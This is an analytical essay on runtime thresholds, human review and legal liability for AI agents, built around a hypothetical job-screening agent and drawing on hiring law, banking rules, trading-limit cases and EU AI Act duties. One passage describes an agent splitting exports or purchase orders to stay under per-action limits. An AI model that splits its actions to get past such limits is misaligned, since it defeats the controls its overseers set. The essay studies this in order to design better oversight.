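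Preparing reviews better has more direct support. Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the exact action that will run and checking again if its details change after approval. To review a rejection, the recruiter would need the job requirements, the original CV and the parts of it that the agent failed to read. If the employer shows only "Send rejection to applicant 4,117?", the recruiter has little information on which to base a decision.

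An employer could also have recruiters examine the agent's criteria before it screens anyone. If the criteria would mark applicants down for gaps in employment, a recruiter can stop that in one review. Someone who sees the rejections one at a time may never notice the pattern.

### Test cases and unanswered requests

An employer can test how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting cases with known answers. For example, it could attach a wrongful rejection to a qualified candidate's application and place it in the review queue, with the rejection email blocked. The share of planted cases that recruiters catch estimates the catch rate in the cost formula, which the employer would otherwise have to guess.

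The test takes fairly little reviewer time. To measure a catch rate near 80% to within ten percentage points, at 95% confidence, an employer needs about 62 planted cases. At three a day, that means about nine minutes of review each working day for a month. The employer would also have to spread the cases over the day, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on.

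An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. It reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Planted cases might keep reviewers alert as well as test them, but none of these experiments examined whether they do. Planted cases also cover only errors that the employer knows how to construct. Detecting a bias that shows up only across hundreds of rejections requires a statistical check of the outcomes.

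The last choice is what the system does if nobody answers. Kaptein and colleagues recommend timeouts that block the action when the policy engine stops responding, and an employer can apply the same rule when a recruiter doesn't respond. Similarly, auto mode prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and ends the run if there is no user to ask.

If the engine blocks an action until a reviewer answers, a staff shortage is easy to notice because rejections pile up and somebody complains. If the engine instead allows the action after an hour without an answer, it sends out unreviewed rejections and the shortage doesn't show in the queue. Delaying a rejection usually does little harm, but delaying an interview invitation can mean the applicant loses the job, so an employer that holds invitations for review needs a second person to answer when the first one doesn't.

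## What older numeric rules show about box-ticking

When a recruiter approves a rejection without reading it, the employer meets the measurable part of its oversight duty but doesn't serve the duty's purpose. This kind of box-ticking is an old problem in fields such as hiring law and banking, where regulators turned legal duties into numbers decades ago. Both fields have records that show how companies respond.

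### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, which the OSCAL control borrowed for credit data, comes from guidelines on selecting staff that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other US agencies adopted in 1978. An employer first works out what share of each group's applicants it selected, then compares each share with the highest one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

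The EEOC (1978) wrote that the agencies would generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection process puts the group at a disadvantage. In an example from the EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979), an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The hiring rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.5.

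The agencies called this a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition", that would keep their attention on serious discrepancies. They allowed exceptions in both directions. Suppose the job-screening agent invites 2,000 of 20,000 men and 1,700 of 20,000 women to interview. The ratio is 0.85, which passes, but if the agent treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a million. A small firm that invites five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, which fails, although chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. The guidelines let the agencies find adverse impact in the first case and disregard the ratio in the second. US courts use both the ratio and tests of statistical significance, and the two often disagree.

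*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three-step legal test for this kind of discrimination. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

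The ratio matters only at the first step. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. An agent that marks applicants down for employment gaps might pass with a ratio of 0.82 while measuring nothing the job requires, and a lifting test for warehouse staff might be lawful despite failing with 0.6.

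A passing ratio can also hide a problem. The agencies look first at the whole selection process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually leave its components alone. An employer whose agent favours men and whose interviewers favour women by the same amount would pass. The EEOC also told employers that they needn't compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of applicants in four subgroups and selects 60% of white men and Black women, but only 40% of white women and Black men. The ratios by sex and by race are both 1, but the ratio of white women's selection rate to white men's is 0.67. The agencies thought such a pattern unlikely if the selection procedure was neutral and objective.

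The Office of Legal Counsel has a different objection. In June 2026 it called the guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will adjust those outcomes by race. It cites New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination.

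Something similar could happen with the job-screening agent. If it invites 100 of 1,000 men and 75 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.75. Inviting five more women raises the ratio to 0.8, but the agent still marks down everyone else with a gap in employment. Under the guidelines, an employer with a failing ratio normally has to produce evidence that its selection procedure is valid for the job. An employer is box-ticking when it treats 0.8 as the goal instead of investigating why the ratio was lower.

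The EEOC may soon remove the guidelines from its rules. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, but none had appeared when it published its report. The change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* shows that the Labor Department's copy was still in the federal code in June 2026.

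Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that liability for disparate impact will outlast the guidelines because it doesn't depend on them. If a company copied 0.8 into its software, the number could therefore lose its official source while the company's legal duty remains.

### Local Law 144, a score without a cutoff

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires a score but no minimum score and no action based on it. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year by sex, race and combinations of the two. They must post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure. Employers that don't comply can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

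For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audit reports and notices to candidates in late 2023, as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and job listings. Among 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

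These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 30%, and an interview and a written test 35% each, may be outside the law. If it raised the score's weight to 40% and lowered the other two to 30% each, it would be covered. The job-screening agent, which sends rejections without human review, would be covered too.

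Employers make this judgement themselves, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging it. An employer without a posted audit might use no such tool, consider its tool out of scope, still be looking for an auditor, or be withholding a finished audit. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when outsiders can't tell which is true. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 responded, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

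Employers with bad results have a reason not to publish them. A single violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit may cost much more, and a low published ratio could be used as evidence in one. In a companion study, auditors said many tools, if not most, fall below 0.8, and some said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Yet only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Employers may be withholding bad results, but the published audits can't prove it.

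In a later study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because the reports in the first study contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about half of reports of that length would contain at least one.

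### What the published ratios measured

Even the audits that employers did publish often say little about how their tools treat applicants. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, they assumed that all x unknown applicants belonged to one group. That group's true selection rate must then lie between two limits:

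selected / (applicants + x) ≤ rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of exactly 0.8, and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. If all 20 are women, the women's selection rate could be anything from 33% to 50%, depending on how many of them it selected, and the ratio anything from 0.67 to 1. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

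Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law permits test data when an employer has too little of its own, and in at least one case the auditor gave invented applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so such an audit tends to produce good ratios whatever the tool does. Other audits pooled data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit.

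The prescribed calculation can also use a different cutoff from the employer's. For tools that score applicants, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top scorers. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. An employer that checks the job-screening agent for bias should therefore measure outcomes at the cutoff the agent uses.

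Auditors didn't agree on how to calculate the ratio. The law requires them to divide by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, had problems with the data, the ratios and the choice of metrics when they built software to automate compliance with the law. Their company sells audits, but Gerchick and colleagues, who have no product to sell, report some of the same problems.

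Enforcement did little to correct any of this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed the postings of 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same postings. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more staff and money. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects it to look more closely at algorithmic decisions.

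Local Law 144 is also the best evidence for requiring published numbers. Employers had to post their results, so Gerchick and colleagues could discover the random test data and calculate the effect of the missing answers, and the Comptroller's auditors could recheck the department's work. If the law had only required employers to use hiring tools "fairly", each employer could have declared that it did, and outsiders would have had nothing to recalculate.

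An employer can choose a flattering way to measure its agent, just as it can choose a flattering audit. It has less room to declare itself outside the AI Act, though, because software that profiles job applicants is always high-risk. But the Act's high-risk duties don't require the employer to publish its runtime cutoff or how often it stops an action, so researchers couldn't repeat this kind of study.

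### Staying just under a limit

Banking rules have a number, a cutoff and a resulting action. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, under rules that go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Customers soon learned to split larger sums to avoid the reports, and Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime in 1986.

The 2015 indictment of Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, describes a typical pattern. After bank staff asked about his withdrawals of $50,000, Hastert switched to amounts below $10,000. He made at least 106 of these smaller withdrawals, totalling $952,000, an average of just under $9,000 each. He later pleaded guilty to structuring.

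But behaviour near the limit is a poor sign of the crime the limit was meant to expose. In 2017, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the US tax service, examined a sample of structuring investigations and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. A shopkeeper may keep deposits small to avoid paperwork, or because the shop's insurance covers only a limited amount of cash.

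An agent can split its work too, like the purchasing agent that divides an order to stay under €5,000, and it may do so without anyone intending to evade a rule. If an error message mentions a limit of 1,000 records per export, an agent trying to finish its task may export 500 at a time. Banks must add up a customer's cash transactions within a day. A policy engine could add up an agent's exports in the same way, but it would need another rule for exports spread over several tasks.

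Because any fixed limit leaves such gaps, banks must also report transactions that look suspicious, including some well below $10,000. This duty is a standard, meaning it requires judgment, and it creates a different problem.

### Fines that produce too many reports

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models a bank that must decide which transactions to report as suspicious. The bank knows more about its customers than the government does. It pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, but not if it reports an innocent one. As fines rise, the bank reports transactions it finds less and less suspicious, until its reports no longer help investigators decide where to look.

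A simplified version shows how this happens. If a report costs the bank c, a missed case costs it a fine F, and the government discovers every missed case, the bank should report any transaction whose probability of being laundering is above

c / F

Suppose a bank has 100 transactions that each have a 50% chance of being money laundering, 10,000 that each have a 0.5% chance, and many more that have almost no chance. Each report costs $50. Investigators can examine 1,000 reports, and the reports don't show how suspicious the bank was.

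| Fine for a missed case | Bank's cutoff | Reports | Laundering among the reports | Cases that investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $5,000 | 1% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $50,000 | 0.1% | 10,100 | 100 | about 10 |

With the highest fine, the bank reports twice as many real cases as it does with the middle fine, but investigators find only a fifth as many. Takáts suggests lower fines or a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $450 would raise the cost of a report to $500, which would bring the cutoff under the highest fine back to 1%. He also points out that as US fines rose, banks filed more reports while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This fits the model, although other changes in enforcement could have contributed.

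The table also shows two opposite ways a company can set a bad cutoff for an agent. An employer that pays for reviews but bears little of the harm to applicants benefits from a cutoff that rarely stops anything. A compliance officer who expects blame for every missed violation, but none for wasting recruiters' time, benefits from one that stops almost everything. In both cases the employer can truthfully say that it has a threshold and a human reviewer.

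The comparison with banks has limits. The government has to read a bank's surplus reports, but an employer pays its own recruiters to review an agent's decisions, so it has a reason not to send them too many. A provider that sets the agent's default cutoff doesn't have that reason. To avoid blame, it could hold every rejection for approval and leave its customers to pay for the reviews. Penalties can also push in the other direction, as they have for trading firms with badly set limits.

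An employer could detect both problems. If recruiters rarely overturn a held rejection but still catch planted test cases, the cutoff is probably too low. To find out whether it is too high, someone must check a sample of the rejections that went out without review. Similarly, investigators would learn more from a bank's reports if each one included the bank's estimate of how likely laundering was.

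### Legal judgements inside compliance software

Most companies buy much of their compliance software, so the person who sets a cutoff may not work for the company that is responsible for it. In *Technologies of Compliance* (2010), the American legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger studied the software that banks and other firms used to measure and control their risks. He argued that this software lets programmers interpret legal requirements, hides how uncertain the risks are, and encourages managers to trust its output too much. Because the code is hard to inspect, regulators and directors may not notice that anyone has made a legal judgement. Bamberger thought these weaknesses played a critical part in the 2008 financial crisis.

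The credit check in the OSCAL pipeline, which leaves the code to choose the "positive" outcome, is a small modern example. A policy engine for agents also applies the programmer's interpretation to each action before a lawyer could review it. But if the engine stores the rule version behind each decision, as VeriWeave Govern does, an auditor can at least find and test that interpretation afterwards.

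Duties stated only in words can also lead to box-ticking, so Bamberger's criticism doesn't imply that companies would do better with them. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to civil rights laws, which left "discrimination" largely undefined. Employers created anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices, whether or not these changed whom they hired. Edelman called such measures symbolic structures. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, analysed about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly accepted the existence of these structures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, which made the employers' idea of compliance part of the law.

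The legal scholar Ari Ezra Waldman applied this theory to data protection in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020). He described companies that complied through paper trails, training sessions and assessment forms, often using outside vendors' products, while changing little in the design of their services. In both fields, vague duties let companies define compliance for themselves. A numeric threshold leaves less room for this if the law also fixes what to measure and outsiders can see the result. Local Law 144 fixed the formula but let employers decide whether the law applied to them and use weak data, so they could still comply symbolically in those two ways.

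A company could use a runtime threshold as a symbolic structure just as easily as it could use a complaints office. It could show a court a policy engine, a cutoff of 0.6 and a log of 40,000 checks, all of which would exist even if the score had nothing to do with wrongful rejections. Edelman's findings suggest that a court might be impressed. Her evidence comes only from American courts, so European courts might react differently.

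The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so there is little evidence of how companies will meet them in practice. *From Paper Compliance to Runtime Enforcement* is one firsthand account, written by Tsinaforniotis, the chief executive of a Greek company that sells AI systems to public authorities. The company at first treated compliance for its legal research tool as a documentation task and produced risk assessments, transparency notices and data policies. Once the tool was in use, Tsinaforniotis concluded that these documents described how it was supposed to behave rather than how it actually behaved. The company then required every answer to cite a paragraph in a source document. For its transcription software, it set a separate confidence threshold for each language, and a person checks any text that falls below it.

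This account supports the case for runtime checks, but it is an anecdote from a company that sells compliance software, and it includes no error rates from before or after the change. The new check could also become a formality, because software can easily confirm that an answer cites a paragraph, but deciding whether the paragraph supports the answer takes legal judgement. The company also sells a platform that drafts the technical documentation and fundamental rights assessments that the AI Act requires, already filled in for the customer's system. This may help a small firm without a lawyer, but the firm could then file an assessment of its risks without having thought about them.

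## Who is responsible when a threshold is set wrongly

Suppose the job-screening agent rejects a qualified applicant. The rejection has a risk score of 0.55 and the cutoff is 0.6, so the policy engine lets the email go out. At least eight parties may have contributed to the mistake:

| Party | Its part in the threshold |
|---|---|
| Model maker | Supplies the language model and can change the agent's behaviour by updating it |
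| Agent provider | Designs the agent and usually chooses the score and the default cutoff |
| Compliance-tool vendor | Supplies the policy engine, often with suggested limits |
| Deployer (the employer) | Accepts the default cutoff or sets its own |
| Employee who chose the number | Enters the cutoff on the employer's behalf |
| Reviewer | Approves or stops the rejections that the engine holds |
| Standards body | May define how to measure risk, or how much is acceptable |
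| Regulator | May fix a limit, or judge one after something goes wrong |

The agent itself can't be held responsible. In 2024 Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot was responsible for its own misleading advice about fares. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

Who should answer depends partly on what went wrong. There are four different faults:

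- **A wrong number.** The score works, but the evidence available at the time pointed to a cutoff of 0.3, not 0.6.
- **A wrong quantity.** The score rises with the length of the task, for example, so no cutoff could separate wrongful rejections from justified ones.
- **A right number gone stale.** The cutoff worked until the model maker released a new version or applicants began sending photographs of their CVs.
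- **A right number ignored.** The engine held the rejection and the recruiter approved it unread, or the engine only wrote a warning into a log that nobody checked.

### How the AI Act divides the work

Under Article 14(3) of the AI Act, the provider builds some oversight measures into the system before selling it and identifies others for the deployer to carry out (Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A runtime threshold could be either kind. The provider might fix the cutoff at 0.6, or supply an adjustable one and tell the deployer how to set it. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, so a provider that ships an adjustable cutoff with no explanation has probably failed in its own duty.

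Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the employer has reason to think that the agent endangers people's rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using it. These duties apply mainly to stale and ignored thresholds. The company holds them, not the employee who typed in 0.6 or the recruiter who clicked "approve".

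Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. It then takes on all the provider's duties, including risk management, and the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system.

An employer would be in the last position if it used a general office assistant to sort CVs even though the assistant's provider had consistently excluded recruitment. It would have to judge the residual risk itself. The original provider must normally hand over documentation and disclose known failure modes, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

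It is harder to tell whether moving a cutoff is a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Suppose the instructions allow cutoffs from 0.4 to 0.7. An employer that moves from 0.6 to 0.65 is making a planned change, but one that bypasses the limit and sets 0.95, so that almost nothing reaches a recruiter, has arguably undermined compliance with Article 14 and become the provider. A provider could avoid the question by allowing any value from 0 to 1, but it would then have to show in its assessment that oversight still works at 0.95.

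An agent's behaviour can also change when nobody has changed its settings. Nannini and colleagues note that distinguishing expected adaptation from substantial modification is a specific difficulty for agents, and that the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance on agents by early 2026.

The vendor of a policy engine has fewer duties. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, so an agent provider that builds Microsoft's free toolkit into its system can't demand such an agreement.

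### What following a standard would prove

Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply only once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, and only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If the risk management standard requires a provider to document how it chose its cutoff, a provider that does so gains a presumption that its method complies, but not that its cutoff of 0.6 does. A standard that capped the rate of missed violations at 1% would protect a provider that stayed within the cap until an authority showed that the system broke the law anyway.

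The Commission can also adopt "common specifications" under Article 41 if the standards bodies miss their deadline or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, provided that no suitable standard is expected soon. A system that follows these specifications gets the same presumption. A provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission could therefore set a maximum failure rate for recruitment software without a new law.

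### Who pays for the harm

Authorities can fine companies that break the AI Act, but a person harmed by an agent has to claim compensation under another law. One candidate is the Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024/2853), which makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. It explicitly covers software, including software used over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

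The directive won't normally help an applicant who loses a job offer because an agent misread their CV, since discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial loss don't trigger liability by themselves. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If a household assistant deletes someone's family photographs and there is no backup, for example, the owner may have a claim.

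Where the directive applies, it covers several of the four faults. The owner of the photographs must prove that the product lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, but not that anyone chose the cutoff carelessly. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", such as a smoke alarm, a court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A policy engine seems to fit this description. If so, it could be defective because its default cutoff let the deletion through, even though the software ran as its programmers intended.

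Manufacturers can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the sale. They can't if the product is still within their control and the defect results from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The ability to send updates counts as control. A provider that can adjust a cutoff remotely therefore has a strong reason to check whether it is out of date.

A third party's contribution to the damage also doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a defective assistant asks to delete the photographs and a technician approves the request without reading it, the manufacturer still owes the owner full compensation. If the owner is the one who approves it, a court may reduce the amount.

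Several companies can be liable for the same damage. A policy engine or language model can count as a component, whose maker is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. The component's maker has a defence if the defect comes from the product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. This defence could protect a vendor that set a cutoff of 0.95 because the agent provider insisted on it, but not one whose own default was too lax. Free software developed outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for defects the software causes.

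A deployer is on the directive's list of liable parties if it develops the agent for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's and puts it into service. Deployers that only use the agent aren't on the list, and neither are standards bodies, regulators or individual reviewers.

### Proving that a number was wrong

An injured person rarely knows what the cutoff was. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and may require it in an understandable form. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, or if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, such as a duty to keep logs. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so a claimant can't use a breach of them to raise this presumption before then.

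A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, a business group has asked the Commission to explain how courts should apply these presumptions. A provider that recorded its test results and its reasons for choosing 0.6 could use those records to contest them.

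The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under them, which matters for agents whose providers update them often. The directive takes effect only through national laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs, twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no visible progress.

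A person generally can't enforce an EU directive directly against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026) therefore overstates its case when it argues that late national laws delay only procedure, not companies' exposure.

A second Commission proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have been more useful to job applicants. It covered fault-based claims, including discrimination claims. It would have made evidence about high-risk systems easier to obtain, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

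The rejected applicant can still sue the employer under equality law. Once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, EU law requires the employer to prove there was none. The employer would have to prove this even if it had bought the cutoff from a vendor.

### When a score is itself a decision

Data protection law gives the applicant another route. The main precedent, the EU Court of Justice's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerns a score from SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weight of each factor secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

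Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. The CJEU held that when the credit agency SCHUFA calculated a person's credit score, it was already making such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Banks in this case refused a loan almost every time the score was low. The court also worried that people would be less protected if only the bank's decision counted, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank couldn't, since it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, concludes that the credit agency must comply, not just the lender.

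The closest match in recruitment to SCHUFA's credit score is the suitability score. If employers reject almost everyone who gets a low score from a provider's software, the provider may be making decisions under Article 22. But SCHUFA was a controller, a party that decides why and how to use personal data. Many software companies process data only on their customers' instructions, in which case the employer would probably remain responsible.

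The runtime threshold can affect whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a rejection. If the cutoff holds 2% of 40,000 rejections for review, a recruiter sees 800 and the other 39,200 go out with no human involvement. The GDPR's recitals give online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example of what the article covers. The *OQ* judgment treats the article as a prohibition in principle. The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, but an employer that relies on contract or consent must let applicants obtain human intervention and contest the result.

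In guidelines from 2018, EU data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to draw up a shortlist. An employer with forty applicants would struggle to make that argument. Each time an employer raises its cutoff, more rejections need one of these exceptions, even if nobody on its staff thought of the cutoff as a data protection setting.

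The 800 held rejections may also be open to challenge. If recruiters approve 99% of them, an applicant could argue that the recruiters draw as strongly on the agent's score as the banks did on SCHUFA's. The employer would need evidence that its recruiters actually reconsider the cases.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

Some US states protect companies that follow a recognised framework. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, protects a defendant that discovers its own violation in one of four ways. The fourth is an internal review, and the Act names compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile as a condition of it. DLA Piper (2025) reads the Act more broadly, as protecting any defendant that "substantially" complies with the profile or a similar framework.

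On either reading, qualifying for the defence doesn't show that a threshold was right. NIST leaves risk tolerance to each organisation, so an employer with a cutoff of 0.3 and another with a cutoff of 0.9 could both substantially comply. A careless cutoff would seldom break the Texas statute's discrimination rule anyway, because the rule requires an intent to discriminate, and unequal outcomes alone aren't sufficient proof of that. Only the attorney general can sue, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. But the attorney general can demand a company's performance metrics and a description of its safeguards, which would probably reveal its thresholds.

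Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, which might have led courts to examine whether a threshold was reasonable. The state repealed the law before it took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

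The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* adds that human review also remains. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The dropped duty of care was the general duty under which a court could have asked whether an employer's threshold of 0.6 was a careful choice.

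### Trading limits that regulators judged

Financial regulators have already had to decide whether limits set by a private company were adequate. Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to stock markets to block orders that exceed "appropriate" limits on credit or capital, and to reject orders of an inappropriate price or size. The rule doesn't specify values for these limits, but it makes the broker responsible for them. A broker may buy the software, but it must generally keep the checks under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

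The SEC brought its first case under the rule against the trading firm Knight Capital over a software failure in 2012. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and an old function on that server began sending orders without stopping. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The SEC put the loss at over $460 million; the firm had first estimated $440 million.

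The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any control that could stop new orders. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion of unintended positions, more than 3,000 times the limit. The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders leaving its system with those that had entered it. Many individual orders looked normal, and the problem was their total. A policy engine that scores one action at a time can miss the same kind of problem. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013.

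In 2016, the SEC found Merrill Lynch at fault for setting some trading limits so high that they were useless. For one stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, the firm allowed a single order of 5 million shares, about 63 days' worth of trading. Erroneous orders from the firm disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million. The SEC could show that the 5-million-share limit was wrong by comparing it with ordinary trading, without deciding what the right limit was.

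The UK's case against Citigroup in 2024 is closer to a failure of human review. In May 2022, a London trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a program that sells shares gradually, which had sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Citigroup lost about $48 million.

The trader had seen a pop-up containing 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible, and could dismiss it without scrolling. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. Their criticisms included slow monitoring and the lack of a block that would have rejected the whole order. They held the firm responsible for a design that let one person override hundreds of warnings at once. An employer that gives recruiters a one-click approval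 screen could face the same criticism.

These cases show that a regulator can enforce a word like "appropriate" without publishing a number. The evidence was also unusually good, since daily trading volumes are public and losses are in dollars. An authority that wanted to judge a hiring cutoff would first have to find out how many of the unreviewed rejections were wrongful. Knight, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup all settled, so no court tested the regulators' reasoning.

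### The Uber test vehicle

Criminal law has treated the people behind a threshold very differently. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

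Two design settings then delayed and limited the car's response. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber's developers were worried about false alarms. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 metres in that time. The software detected this emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, so only 0.2 seconds remained after the delay. The software also had a maximum braking force. If braking that hard couldn't prevent a collision, it was designed to slow the car gradually and sound an alarm for the human operator. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving.

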